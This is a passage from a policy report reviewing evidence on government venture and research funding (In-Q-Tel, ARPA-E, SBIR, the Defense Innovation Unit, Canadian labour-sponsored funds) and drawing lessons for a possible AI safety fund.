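Public data on adoption are limited. By late 2003 In-Q-Tel's companies had delivered more than 50 technologies to the CIA, of which 30 were in pilots and seven in regular use. Smith reported in a 2014 presentation that more than 70 percent of 225 companies had reached a pilot, but gave no figure for lasting use. Because pilots can fail, the 70 percent figure overstates adoption by an unknown amount.

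In-Q-Tel changed how it paid staff to encourage adoption of the products it invested in. Employees once had to take part in a fund that invested alongside In-Q-Tel and shared the returns among them. A new chief executive abolished the fund in 2006 so that staff would concentrate on getting products used. RAND found that annual bonuses depended partly on adoption.

No published study appears to have estimated In-Q-Tel's causal effect on companies or on the agencies. Osama called for an independent evaluation in 2008. Economists have since used public contract data to attempt one for the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology firms. In-Q-Tel's data are much harder to obtain. A spokeswoman told VentureBeat that In-Q-Tel had made net profits, but she would not give the amounts. Its tax filings disclose some payments, including $1.6 million to the encrypted-messaging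 company Wickr for development work, but Dugan (2021) doubts that outsiders can interpret such numbers.

Any evaluation would also have to account for a probably large selection effect. By 2014 In-Q-Tel had examined 13,500 business plans and invested in 225 companies, or one for every 60 plans. A researcher with security clearance could compare the funded companies with those that narrowly missed out at the final stage of vetting. Jaffe's cut-off method might work if In-Q-Tel kept rankings. Otherwise, the researcher could still check whether the agencies later used the rejected companies' products.

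### The Army's fund and NASA's

Congress wanted the US Army to have a fund modelled on In-Q-Tel, and in 2003 the Army launched OnPoint Technologies. The Army had no promise of future money for the fund, so it hired a private firm to run it and limited its investments to portable power, such as batteries and fuel cells for soldiers. OnPoint generally invested $500,000 to $2 million at a time and had to invest alongside private investors. Osama gives a figure of $8 in private money for each OnPoint dollar, which has the same weakness as In-Q-Tel's $40.

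OnPoint had no money for work programmes, so it relied on the prospect of sales to the Army to influence companies. Its managers worked hard to find likely Army buyers before they invested, and part of their pay depended on whether the Army adopted the products. They felt no need for a formal counterpart to the CIA's Interface Center, because they knew the Army well and had only one field to cover. By May 2013 OnPoint listed 12 companies, including a maker of thin solar cells and one of battery controls.

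It is unclear whether paid adaptation or the hope of a large order does more to change a company's plans. RAND did not compare the two funds' results, and the funds differed in too many other ways for a simple comparison to answer the question. The prospect of an order should work best where the buyer is large and its needs are clear, as with batteries for soldiers. Few government bodies buy AI safety tools on that scale, so a safety fund would need work programmes more.

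NASA announced its own fund, Red Planet Capital, in September 2006 and planned to invest about $75 million over five years. The short-lived fund made one investment, in AlterG, which made an "anti-gravity" treadmill, and wrote 90 notes on technologies that might interest NASA. According to Osama, private investors eventually financed 30 of these opportunities. This suggests that the staff could spot promising companies, but also that many of those companies did not need NASA's money.

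In February 2007 the White House budget office proposed to end the programme. Its director, Rob Portman, said that the government should not be "investing in venture capital". RAND reports that the administration feared the fund would displace private money and saw no clear gap for it to fill. That concern was reasonable, but nobody had measured the displacement, and a few months was too short to judge any venture fund. In-Q-Tel kept its funding. A new safety fund may likewise have to survive a loss of political support long before it has results.

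### Trustees with money in the companies

In 2016 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that nearly half of In-Q-Tel's trustees had a financial connection with a company it had funded. One example, in the text that SOFREP reposted, was Forterra. In-Q-Tel invested in the company, which developed tools useful to the military and began to win government contracts. The newspaper also found that In-Q-Tel checked almost all its investment decisions with the CIA, although *Institutional Investor* had earlier described those decisions as autonomous.

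In-Q-Tel replied that it needs people with industry connections to find promising technology. The argument has some merit, since private investors probably wouldn't treat it as an equal if its board knew nobody in the business. A financial tie does not prove that a company was a poor choice. But public money can make a trustee's own shares more valuable, and outsiders cannot check the decision to invest when In-Q-Tel discloses so little about how it selects companies.

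The same problem could be worse in AI safety. Many of the people best able to judge an interpretability tool work for AI developers, or have founded or invested in start-ups. A fund could bar them from decisions about companies in which they have a stake, and disclose their ties unless secrecy is necessary.

### An investor with a different goal

In-Q-Tel's 2026 list of technology areas includes "AI Enablement" and "Trusted Infrastructure". These headings could cover AI assurance (testing, auditing and monitoring to check whether a system behaves as claimed) or ways to make AI faster or easier to deploy, so the list gives little indication of how much In-Q-Tel spends on safety.

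In-Q-Tel chooses technologies that help national security agencies do their work. The companies it has backed include Palantir, which analyses large amounts of data for the military and intelligence agencies, and Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons. Both have succeeded commercially and found government customers, but neither obviously makes safety-differentiated technology. In-Q-Tel's record therefore doesn't show whether a public investor can recognise such technology.

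In-Q-Tel's methods could still serve a safety fund. It will back a company whose market is too small to interest most venture firms, as long as the company has some customers outside government. Many safety products may fit that description. But In-Q-Tel starts with agencies that have a problem, staff who can test a solution, and the ability to buy the product if it works. A safety fund would have to find such a customer, or help create one, before it could write a work programme specifying what a company should build.

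## ARPA-E and the gap between invention and business success

Unlike In-Q-Tel, the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), part of the US Energy Department, usually cannot introduce a start-up to government agencies that want its product. It funds risky energy research by companies, universities and national laboratories, and the resulting technologies must then compete with established ways of producing power and fuel. Its record is unusually informative because the agency let researchers study its reviewers' scores and published a list of promising applicants it had turned down.

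### How programme directors work

Like DARPA, ARPA-E hires technical experts for short terms and gives them wide freedom. *ARPA-E's Internal Operations*, a chapter of the National Academies' 2017 assessment, reports that the agency had about 15 programme directors and a budget of roughly $280 million a year, a tenth of DARPA's. Directors serve for three years, so they have little reason to make cautious choices to protect a career at the agency.

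A new director looks for what the agency calls "white space", a technical area that other funders have neglected. The director consults researchers and companies, then defends a plan before colleagues whose job is to attack it. The resulting programme has numerical targets. BEEST, launched in 2010 with $35 million, aimed for electric-car batteries that cost $250 per kilowatt-hour or less, when lithium-ion systems typically cost $800 to $1,200. Its teams tried competing approaches, including new anode materials, new manufacturing processes and batteries without lithium.

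Applicants first send a short concept paper, and the agency invites some of them to submit a full proposal. About 5 percent get through both stages. Outside experts score the full proposals, but the director decides which ones to recommend, and the head of the agency nearly always agrees.

The average award is $2.3 million. Every quarter the director meets the team and rates the project green, yellow or red. If the team has missed a milestone, the director tries to find out why, and may lower the target, move the date or drop the milestone. If the team has met a milestone easily, the director may make later ones harder.

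Each project also has a "technology-to-market" adviser, who helps the team look for customers and investors. Young companies told the National Academies that the advice worked well, while companies with their own marketing experience got little from it. The committee recommended fitting the help to the recipient. It also warned that a milestone for attracting investors could burden a team that did not yet know whether its technology worked.

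### Choosing against the reviewers' scores

Many public funders rank proposals by expert score and fund them from the top down until the money runs out. Critics say this favours safe ideas. ARPA-E's directors see the scores but may ignore them, so Goldstein and Kearney were able to compare the directors' choices with the ones a ranking would have made (*Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, 2024).

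Goldstein and Kearney analysed 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, most of them scored by two to four reviewers on a scale of 1 to 5. They labelled a funded proposal "promoted" if it would have missed out under a strict ranking by average score within its programme. BEEST, for example, funded nine of 74 proposals, so any funded proposal outside the top nine counted as promoted. Of 165 completed projects, 55 percent were promoted. The figure would have been close to 69 percent if the scores had made no difference, so the directors evidently took some notice of the reviewers. An extra point of average score raised a proposal's chance of funding by 19 percentage points, compared with 47 under a strict ranking.

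Directors also liked proposals that divided the reviewers. A proposal with scores of 5, 3 and 1 has the same average as one with three scores of 3, but a director was more likely to fund the first. One enthusiastic reviewer helped a proposal, and one hostile reviewer did little harm. The word "creative" appeared in only 2 percent of reviews, but unlike "innovative", it predicted funding even among proposals with the same average score.

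The promoted projects did about as well as the others at producing publications, patent applications and early commercial results such as private investment or a new company, but the estimates are imprecise. Promoted projects were 2.6 percentage points more likely to lead to a patent application, with a standard error of 11.6, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 20 points lower to 25 points higher. Projects with an especially low score from one reviewer were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application. Those reviewers may have seen real weaknesses, but Goldstein and Kearney ran 15 such comparisons, and one or two would probably look significant by chance.

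This is direct and moderately encouraging evidence on picking projects. A strict ranking would have rejected many projects that turned out to be productive. But this doesn't show that the directors did better than the ranking would have, because nobody knows what the high-scoring proposals they rejected would have produced with the same money. The study also ended within about six years of the first awards, too early to see whether the riskiest projects succeeded. The National Academies likewise found no sign that the directors' discretion had reduced short-term performance, but Goldstein and Kearney did that analysis too, as consultants, so it is not independent confirmation.

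ARPA-E's directors could also measure success more easily than a director of an AI safety programme could. Anyone can check whether a battery costs less than $250 per kilowatt-hour, and a cheap enough battery plainly helps to replace petrol. An interpretability programme would need an agreed measure of success before its director could exercise this kind of judgement.

### Changing and stopping projects

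Directors seldom terminate projects early, although early termination is the best-known part of the model. The National Academies found that directors had stopped 25 of 440 projects early, or just under 6 percent. *ARPA-E* (Hart and Kearney, 2017), a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, put the share at about 10 percent. By either estimate, most troubled projects continued in some form. A project rated red had a 29 percent chance of being rated yellow the next quarter and a 5 percent chance of being rated green.

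Adjustment is much more common. At least 45 percent of projects had a milestone added or deleted. The share of projects adjusted is probably higher, because the agency's database did not record changes to an existing milestone's target or date. On average, projects ran half a year longer than planned and cost $0.2 million more.

*Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) found that directors reacted more to poor performance than to strong. Projects whose budgets or timelines directors cut were less likely to produce early results than projects that ended up a similar size. The simplest explanation is that directors correctly spotted the weak projects, but losing money and time could also have made those projects less productive.

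The constant supervision did not seem to depend on one person. About 70 percent of projects changed director at least once, and the National Academies found no evidence that the change harmed them. This finding is relevant to any fund that wants to hire outside experts on short contracts.

### What happened to the start-ups of 2010

To find out whether the awards helped young companies, Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues (2020), in *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E*, built a database of 1,287 American clean-technology firms founded between 2005 and 2010. ARPA-E funded 25 of them in 2010. The researchers compared these with three other groups:

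- start-ups that ARPA-E rejected in 2010 but publicly "encouraged", which suggests that they came close to winning
- start-ups funded that year by the Energy Department's Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy (EERE), which follows established technology roadmaps
- all the other clean-technology start-ups in the database

They left out winners of the department's small-business grants, because only five of those firms resembled the ARPA-E group closely enough.

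The 25 firms were ahead before ARPA-E paid them anything. Of these, 56 percent had already raised venture capital, against 18 percent of the rejected firms, and 56 percent had filed a patent, against 38 percent. Goldstein and colleagues therefore estimated an equation of this form:

ln(expected outcome) = β₁ × ARPA-E + β₂ × Rejected + β₃ × EERE + controls

Each group name stands for 1 if the firm belongs to that group and 0 otherwise. The controls are the firm's age, its branch of clean technology, and its patents and venture capital before 2010. Raising e to the power of a group's coefficient gives the ratio between that group and the other clean-technology firms.

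With controls for only age and branch, ARPA-E firms filed about four times as many patents as the others (β₁ = 1.393). Adding controls for earlier patents and venture capital reduced the ratio to about two (β₁ = 0.712). Half of the apparent advantage was therefore a selection effect, from differences already visible before the award.

The researchers then repeated the analysis on a matched sample of 238 firms, including 23 of the 25. They matched the firms by age, branch and whether they had earlier patents or venture capital. The table compares two groups with the other clean-technology firms in that sample. A value of 1 means no difference, and the brackets give 95 percent confidence intervals.

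| Outcome | ARPA-E start-ups | Rejected applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Patents filed, 2011–2014 | 2.2 (1.5 to 3.2) | 0.6 (0.3 to 1.2) |
| Venture capital raised, 2011–2017 | 1.9 (0.7 to 5.1) | 0.1 (0.01 to 0.9) |
| Odds of a sale or stock-market listing | 0.7 (0.2 to 2.5) | 0.2 (0.05 to 1.1) |
| Odds of surviving to the end of 2019 | 1.4 (0.4 to 4.8) | 0.3 (0.1 to 1.0) |

The patent result is solid for such a small group. It held when the researchers gave more weight to patents cited by later patents, which partly addresses the concern that firms file trivial patents to please a funder. EERE's start-ups did not have this advantage, so government money alone probably does not explain the result.

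The business results are much less certain. An interval from 0.7 to 5.1 is compatible with anything from a small loss of venture capital to a fivefold gain, so the results do not show that ARPA-E made no commercial difference, though people often summarise them that way. Goldstein and colleagues call the result tentative and hope for a larger sample.

ARPA-E's start-ups did better than the rejected applicants. In the matched sample, the rejected firms raised about a tenth as much venture capital as similar clean-technology companies, and the gap between them and the winners was statistically significant. ARPA-E may attract firms with unusually risky or expensive plans, and the award may have lifted the winners from far behind similar companies to about level with them, in which case it had a large effect.

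The gap may instead exist because the directors chose better firms. Goldstein and colleagues doubt that selection explains much of it, since the rejected firms were good enough to be encouraged and the analysis controls for earlier patents and funding. But they acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of selection from the effect of the award without random awards. Directors may well have noticed strengths that don't appear in any database. The list of encouraged applicants covered only 18 percent of rejected applications, and only firms that agreed to describe their technology in public. Firms that already had investors lined up may have had less reason to agree, which would make the rejected group look weaker than it was.

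Jaffe's cut-off method requires a ranking of applications with a cut-off for funding, and ARPA-E's directors do not follow one. Their discretion may have improved their choices, but it also makes it harder to prove that the money worked, which is a trade-off for anyone designing a fund.

### Why a think tank found more private investment

Hart and Kearney had reached a more favourable conclusion in 2017, when the White House was trying to close ARPA-E, arguing that private investors were better placed to finance energy research. They studied 919 clean-energy firms in a commercial database of investment deals and tested whether the roughly 11 percent that had received ARPA-E money raised more than the rest. They did on average, but the difference was significant only at the 10 percent level (coefficient 0.521, standard error 0.293). The result was much stronger for the largest fundraisers,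 with ARPA-E firms having about five times the odds of other firms of being in the top tenth.

The two studies differ mainly in what they controlled for. Hart and Kearney controlled for a firm's founding year, its technology and whether it made hardware, but not for its earlier patents or venture capital. More than half of the 2010 start-ups had raised venture capital before their award, so without that control, the estimated effect of ARPA-E will include some of their earlier success.

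The samples also differ. Hart and Kearney drew on firms in a database of deals, which leaves out many that never attracted an investor, and they included ARPA-E winners from several years. Goldstein and colleagues started from a wider list of companies but had only one early group of winners. A study of averages can also miss an effect on the few largest successes.

Hart and Kearney argue that selection is unlikely to explain the fundraising success of ARPA-E's firms, because ARPA-E's directors have idiosyncratic tastes and venture investors follow the crowd. But in 2010, firms with ARPA-E awards were three times as likely as rejected firms to have venture capital already, so the directors and the investors agreed fairly often. The study is decent evidence that ARPA-E's firms include some very successful fundraisers, but weak evidence that ARPA-E caused their success.

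### What the comparison left out

Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone* (2020) collected objections to the 2020 study from ARPA-E's supporters. The agency complained that the study left out companies that grew out of university projects, such as the battery firm QuantumScape, which was about to go public at a valuation of $3.3 billion. David Danielson, ARPA-E's first programme director and by then an investor in ten of its start-ups, said that adding the missing companies and deals would nearly double the $984 million of venture capital counted in the study. Goldstein replied that she had counted only companies that existed at the time of the award, to compare like with like.

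Both have a point. Leaving out university spin-offs understates what ARPA-E helped to create, but adding them only on ARPA-E's side would have biased the comparison. Danielson also noted that a sale is often a sign of failure, because a company that gives up can usually find someone to buy its technology cheaply. This is a fair criticism of every study that counts exits.

Danielson preferred to judge ARPA-E by its biggest successes. Three companies that had grown out of its projects were together worth $8.5 billion, about 2.5 times everything the agency had spent, which he likened to a 19 percent annual return for taxpayers. That comparison is generous because it credits ARPA-E with the whole value of companies that also had private backers, and because taxpayers owned none of the shares.

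Congress ordered a second evaluation in 2020. According to the environmental news site Grist, the resulting National Academies report found that ARPA-E's $4 billion had led to more than $20 billion in additional funding, and that funded projects were much more likely than rejected ones to win patents and investment. These findings agree with the 2020 study and leave open the same question about selection.

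About 40 percent of grants led other companies to try to replicate the technology, according to a newer finding. Grist calls this "crowding in", although the finding concerns imitation rather than private investment in the funded firm. Imitation benefits the public but often hurts the inventor's shareholders, which supports using grants for this kind of work. The National Academies' *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* also reports that hiring has shifted toward late-career staff and people from national laboratories. It recommends better reporting of lessons from failed projects and performance measures that reward risk-taking.

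### An invention without a buyer

The start-ups of 2010 needed their next investors while private funding was shrinking. According to Hart and Kearney, early-stage private investment in American clean-energy hardware fell from $630 million in 2007 to $69 million in 2013. Energy hardware is slow and costly to develop, and the electricity or fuel it produces has to compete with what customers can already buy. A cleaner product earns little extra if nobody has to pay for pollution.

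Arun Majumdar, ARPA-E's first director, told Physics Today that the agency's job was to research breakthrough technologies and never included creating businesses. He wanted a carbon tax, clean-energy standards or government purchases to create demand, because "without selling, the pipeline is clogged". ARPA-E cannot supply any of these. It has tried to help its inventions progress by paying for larger demonstrations, which can persuade investors that a machine works at full size but do not create demand for it. The first two awards in 2020 under its demonstration programme, SCALEUP, were worth $19.9 million and $4.6 million. A successor, SCALEUP Ready, received $50 million for each of 2025 and 2026, according to R&D World, and accepts only technology that ARPA-E has already funded.

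The armed forces have sometimes filled the gap. After ARPA-E ran a programme on efficient cooling, the Navy joined a second round that gave $8.5 million to five of the companies to help save fuel for soldiers in extreme conditions. The military had its own reasons to want the product, since soldiers in hot places need cooling and fuel is expensive to deliver to them. By March 2016, 22 ARPA-E start-ups had received money from some part of the Defense Department.

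AI safety companies, like clean energy companies, could struggle to turn inventions into successful businesses. ARPA-E's record makes it plausible that expert directors with public money could help small companies produce more and better safety inventions. It gives much less reason to expect those companies to find customers, unless a regulator requires their products or a public body buys them.

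## US small-business grants and what happens when officials specify the technology

ARPA-E's directors do not strictly follow a ranking when they choose what to fund, so it is hard to tell how much the money contributed to their start-ups' success. The Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR) ranks its applicants and funds those above a fixed cutoff, which makes it the best source of causal evidence on how public money affects young technology firms.

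Congress created the programme in 1982. By 2017, eleven federal agencies had to spend 3.2 percent of their outside research budgets on it (Howell 2019, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*). Applicants must be majority American-owned and have fewer than 500 employees. They first compete for a Phase 1 award, typically $150,000 for nine months of work to show that an idea is feasible. Winners may then apply for a Phase 2 award of about $1 million, which funds a fuller demonstration over two years. The government takes no shares and does not require matching private money.

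The programme is weaker evidence about public shareholders, partly because it attracts different firms. In *Small Business Innovation Applied to National Needs*, Myers, Lanahan and Johnson (2025) matched the awards with venture deals and found that SBIR firms pursue very different strategies from venture-backed ones.

### Comparing firms on either side of the line

Energy Department officials rank the applicants in each competition, partly using written reviews by outside scientists. A separate office then decides how many awards to make. The average competition has 11 applicants and 1.7 awards. Because the officials don't know the number of awards when they rank the applicants, they can't easily ensure that a favourite wins one.

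Researchers can therefore apply Jaffe's cut-off method, which economists call a regression discontinuity design, and look for a jump in results at the funding line. Each competition has only one pair of firms at the line, so they combine hundreds of competitions.

### Which firms grew faster, and where

Early studies of the programme had no rankings to use. *The Government as Venture Capitalist* (Lerner, 1999) compared early winners with similar firms over a decade. The winners grew significantly faster and were more likely to attract venture capital, but only in regions that already had substantial venture investment. The advantage was greatest in high-technology industries, and firms that won several awards did no better than those that won one.

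In slides for the National Academies, the economist Sabrina Howell contrasted Lerner's study with a less favourable one by Wallsten (2000), who compared 367 grant winners with 90 rejected applicants from the early 1990s. Wallsten found no measurable effect on employment and concluded that the grants had displaced the firms' own research spending. Lerner's method could not rule out that officials had chosen better firms. Such selection should have made the grants look good in Wallsten's comparison too, so the lack of an employment effect is harder to dismiss.

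Lerner suggested that the regional pattern might arise because politicians steer awards to weaker firms in their own districts, or because firms that depend on grants cluster where venture capital is scarce. Howell later found little support for either explanation in the Energy Department's data. Senior members of the relevant congressional committees attracted more grants to their areas, but the effect was very small. Firms with many awards were no more common in places with little venture capital. The simplest remaining explanation is that a successful prototype is worth more when investors nearby can pay for the next step.

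### A small first award and a large second one

*Financing Innovation* (Howell 2017) uses the rankings to study the Energy Department's grants. An earlier version, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014), covers 7,436 firms, with rankings from 1995 onwards. A Phase 1 award raised a firm's chance of later venture capital from 10 to 19 percent, and more than half of the increase came within a year. The award also raised the share of firms that ever earned revenue from 52 to 63 percent.

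The effect on patents is positive, but its size is uncertain. In the 2019 report, Howell estimated an increase of about 250 percent when weighting patents by later citations. A National Academies review quotes the 2017 study's figure of "at least 30 percent."

The awards helped most where private money was hardest to get. They raised the chance of getting venture capital by 16.8 percentage points for firms less than three years old, compared with 9.2 for older firms. The gain was 18.1 points in immature technologies such as solar and wind, and 7.2 in established ones such as coal and gas. It was also smaller when American venture investors were making more deals. With so much private money now going into AI, a grant to an ordinary AI start-up would probably add little. Secure hardware may be a better candidate, because new chip designs have much in common with energy, which Cohen et al. (2026)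 describe as a field with thin private markets, high technical uncertainty and long development timelines.

Phase 2 awards were far less effective, although they were about seven times as large. Howell found no consistent effect on venture capital, and most estimates were slightly negative, though imprecise. One reason is that many of the best firms did not apply for Phase 2. Of the Phase 1 winners that did not apply, 19 percent raised venture capital within two years, compared with 8 percent of those that applied and won. In NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell blames the eligibility rules, which excluded firms that had changed their business strategy or were more than half owned by investors. A safety fund with similar rules could lose the firms that had learned most from their first award.

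In 2012 the department spent $111.9 million on 111 Phase 2 awards and $38.3 million on 257 Phase 1 awards. Howell calculated that moving all the Phase 2 money to Phase 1 would have funded about 750 more firms. That figure probably overstates the benefit, since some firms may value a first award partly for the chance of a second. But the result supports making many small investments before a few large ones, at least where $150,000 can pay for an informative test, which it often can't for a new chip.

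### Officials' rankings did not predict success

After Howell accounted for which firms had won grants, a higher rank barely predicted whether a firm would raise venture capital. The officials had expert reviews and considered commercial potential, but they could not tell which of these firms investors would later back.

If the rankings contain no useful information about a firm's prospects, a rational investor should learn nothing from an award. Howell concluded that the money itself probably helped, by paying for a prototype that investors could judge. Oscilla Power, a Seattle wave-energy company, won a Phase 1 award in May 2011 and raised $1.6 million from venture investors that November. Its chief executive said that the testing had helped and that the award had no value as an endorsement. Nearly all of the 30 venture capitalists Howell interviewed agreed. Investors may well learn more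 from In-Q-Tel's endorsement, since its specialists can spend months examining a company.

The rankings might still be useful for something Howell didn't measure, such as identifying the technology with the greatest public benefit. A safety fund should probably use its experts to judge whether a product would reduce risk, and use cheap early tests to assess its commercial prospects.

It is still partly unclear whether the awards increased total venture investment or only shifted it to winners from other firms. If winners took money from losing applicants, the awards' effect should have been larger when winners and losers were from the same city, because venture firms tend to invest locally. The difference was small and statistically insignificant (11.9 points against 9.9). Howell could not test whether winners took money from firms that had never applied.

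### The Air Force asks firms for their own ideas

The Air Force traditionally ran SBIR competitions for very specific products, such as a durable, electrically conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. In May 2018 it added "Open" competitions, in which a firm could propose anything it thought the Air Force might need. It also kept running the old kind, now called "Conventional".

Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *Opening up Military Innovation*. In both, three government evaluators independently scored the technology, the team and the commercial potential, and the Air Force funded proposals that scored above a cutoff set by the budget. Open awards were smaller, at about $50,000 for three months' work, compared with $150,000 for nine months. The main sample contained 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. The researchers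 followed them until early 2023.

In simplified form, they estimated

outcome = β₁ × Award + β₂ × Award × Open + controls

where Award is 1 for a winner and 0 for a loser, and Open is 1 in an Open competition and 0 in a Conventional one. The controls include a firm's score and its rank relative to the line. The effect of a Conventional award is β₁, and the effect of an Open award is β₁ + β₂. For later defence contracts outside the SBIR programme, β₁ was −0.086 and β₂ was 0.200, so an Open award raised the chance of a contract by 11.4 percentage points.

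| Outcome | Effect of a Conventional award | Effect of an Open award |
|---|---|---|
| Defence contract outside SBIR | −8.6 points, not significant | +11.4 points |
| Venture capital | None found | About +12 points |
| Any patent | Negative, weakly significant | +8.9 points |
| Highly original patent | None found | +7 points |
| Further SBIR awards | Positive, weakly significant | None found |

A highly original patent is one that draws on earlier patents from an unusually wide range of fields. The confidence interval for defence contracts is wide, so the 11.4-point estimate is imprecise, but the gap between the two kinds of competition remained when the method was changed in many ways. Conventional awards also had no benefit between 2003 and 2016, which makes it unlikely that the Open competitions had just drawn away the good projects.

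The increase in further SBIR awards is the problem officials had hoped to escape. Some firms, known as "SBIR mills", live on a series of research awards and rarely sell a product. A narrow specification suits them, because winning depends more on skill at answering the government's requests than on having other customers. An Open applicant, by contrast, typically adapts something it is already developing for the civilian market. If the Air Force shows interest, the firm can use that to persuade private investors that a large customer exists.

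### Were the Open applicants just better firms?

The Open competitions attracted different applicants, 9.7 percent of whom had already raised venture capital, compared with 2.3 percent of Conventional applicants. The cut-off method compares winners and losers within each competition, so this difference does not bias either estimate. But an award might do more for the kind of firm that Open attracts, in which case the wording of the competition would matter less than which firms apply.

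Howell and colleagues tested this by controlling for each firm's age, size and technology, which barely changed the results. They also looked at 507 firms that had applied to a Conventional competition before trying an Open one. Among these firms, an Open award raised the chance of a defence contract by 15.1 percentage points and of a highly original patent by 10.7. The effect on venture capital was no longer significant once they added the controls.

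The most useful test for a safety fund compared competitions within the Conventional programme. The researchers gauged how specific each competition was by using software to measure how varied its proposals were, on the theory that a narrow request attracts similar proposals. Awards in the less specific competitions led to more and better patents than awards in the highly specific ones. The evidence that they also led to more defence contracts was weaker, and there was no significant difference in venture capital.

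Unobserved differences between firms may still explain some of Open's advantage in defence contracts and venture capital, up to about half in a worst-case calculation. Even so, the study is strong evidence that narrow specifications were part of the problem.

It also casts doubt on more favourable figures for the whole defence programme. The National Academies' *Review of the SBIR and STTR Programs at the Department of Defense* (2026) compared 5,919 winners from 2012 to 2020 with 34,351 other research contractors. It found that 18 percent of the winners had raised private money, compared with 6 percent of the others. The gap was 9 percentage points after adjusting for age, size, location and other characteristics. The adjusted gap in the share holding a patent was about 23 points.

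The committee warned that these gaps may exist because the department chose stronger firms. The Air Force study makes that explanation more likely. It found that Conventional awards had no measurable effect on venture capital or patents, and most of the period came before Open competitions began. The committee also found a stronger link between awards and patenting among firms with at least five awards. It suggested that repeated projects build expertise, but the reason may instead be that inventive firms win more often. In the Energy Department's data, each earlier award reduced the effect of a new one on citation-weighted patents by 20 percent.

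### What a safety fund would have to specify

These results are a problem for any fund that wants to steer technology. The Air Force could accept almost any idea because it is a huge buyer with many different needs. A safety fund that did the same would mostly receive proposals for products that firms were already building for paying customers, so it would speed up AI development in general. If it described the exact tool it wanted, it might end up supporting AI firms that live on grants, as SBIR mills do.

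The Open competitions did not ask for any particular technology, so they are best understood as a way to find and speed up useful firms. Their success is not evidence that the Air Force steered those firms, because Howell and colleagues measured contracts, investment and patents and did not examine whether an award changed the kind of technology a firm built.

A broad theme such as "reduce the risk of AI systems deceiving their users" states the purpose and leaves firms free to find the method, unlike a request to "replace this silver paint". Howell and colleagues themselves point to the Energy Department, whose grants worked well and whose 2022 topics included "Advanced Subsurface Energy Technologies". They consider such topics closer to the less specific Conventional competitions.

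That comparison is suggestive, but the 2022 topics came after the grants Howell studied. In the 2014 paper, she called the department's competitions "highly specific", citing examples such as "Solar Powered Water Desalination". The department also had more first-time winners than the Pentagon, which might explain its better results. Still, a request for solar-powered desalination lets a firm decide how to build the machine and whom to sell it to, whereas a replacement for one kind of aircraft paint has few possible customers. How many technical approaches and buyers a request allows may matter more than how precisely it states the goal.

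A safety fund could therefore specify a problem and a test, and let applicants choose the technology. It might ask for ways to find hidden backdoors in AI models and score applicants on how well they find planted ones. Firms could study a model's internal workings, examine its behaviour or try something the fund had not considered. Nobody has yet used a funding cut-off to compare this sort of competition with fully open ones, so it is a reasonable inference from the Air Force results that this design would work, but they do not establish it.

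A theme as broad as "AI safety" would also encourage safetywashing. This would not show up in the Air Force's three scores, so the fund would need to score safety separately.

Governments sometimes narrow their requests. In 2022 Congress required every part of the Defense Department that runs an SBIR programme to hold at least one Open competition a year. After the programme was renewed in 2026, the department issued more than 90 topics, according to ExecutiveGov, and a senior official promised to align the money with "our most urgent warfighting needs". An AI safety fund could face similar pressure to favour whatever its ministers consider urgent that year.

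### Finding buyers for products that work

The Defense Innovation Unit, set up in 2015 to bring commercial technology into the Pentagon, already describes military needs without setting restrictive technical requirements and invites short proposals. About 6 percent of proposals since 2016 have won a prototype contract. If the prototype succeeds, the unit lists the product in a catalogue that defence agencies can buy from.

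Kapstein, Ospital and Wolff (2026), in *Defence innovation and procurement reform*, estimated how a listing affects a firm's contracts. They matched 115 listed firms with 456 other defence suppliers of similar location, industry and products, then compared how the two groups changed over time. For example, if the share of listed firms with a contract rose from 40 to 55 percent while the share of similar unlisted firms rose from 40 to 43 percent, the estimated effect would be 15 − 3 = 12 percentage points. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any advantage that stays constant over time.

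The actual estimate was 11.7 points, averaged over the year of listing and the next. The value of contracts also rose by roughly 370 to 450 percent, though these percentages are unreliable because they combine firms that won their first contract with firms whose contracts grew. Kapstein and colleagues found no effect on patents. The unit appears to help the military buy technology that firms already have, with no sign that it leads the firms to invent more.

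The estimate is best read as the combined effect of the catalogue listing and the successful prototype that came just before it, so they are too generous in calling it strong causal evidence. A firm enters the catalogue only after its prototype has worked, and a working prototype would probably have led to some sales without a listing. The matched firms had not passed that test. Using firms that the unit would list later as the comparison group gave a similar result, which makes it less likely that listed firms were just better all along, but does not separate the effect of the listing from that of the prototype.

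Credit is also hard to divide between programmes. Anduril, which In-Q-Tel backed, won its first US government contract through an Open Air Force competition in 2019 and entered the catalogue in 2021, so each programme can count it as a success. Of the 114 listed firms in the main estimate, 49 had also received SBIR money from the Defense Department, although the result held when they were excluded.

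A similar catalogue for AI safety could list assurance tools that had passed a trial with a public agency. It would help firms whose products already work but whose potential customers don't know about them or find them hard to buy. The Pentagon's catalogue is backed by a large defence budget, and a listing couldn't do much for safety firms until agencies had money to buy their tools.

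## Canada's subsidised funds and the international evidence on crowding out

A research grant rarely takes a deal from a venture firm, because the government does not ask for shares. A public fund that buys shares bids for the same companies as private investors and can displace them by paying more. One of the most closely studied cases is Canada, where governments paid savers to put money into venture funds.

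### How the tax credits worked

Quebec created the first labour-sponsored venture capital corporation in the early 1980s, and most other provinces followed in the early 1990s. These funds invested individuals' savings in small and medium-sized private companies. Each fund needed a trade union sponsor, which appointed at least half of the directors but had little or no financial stake. Hired managers usually ran the fund. Cumming and MacIntosh (2003), in *Comparative Venture Capital Governance*, report that the funds held more than C$11 billion by the end of 2001, more than all other Canadian private equity investors combined.

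Savers received a tax credit of 15 percent from the federal government and usually another 15 percent from their province. They could also deduct the investment from their taxable income if they held it in a retirement account. For an Ontario saver in 2002, the credits and the deduction cut the cost of C$5,000 in shares to between C$1,180 and C$2,390, depending on income. A saver who held the shares for the required eight years could therefore double their money even if the fund earned nothing.

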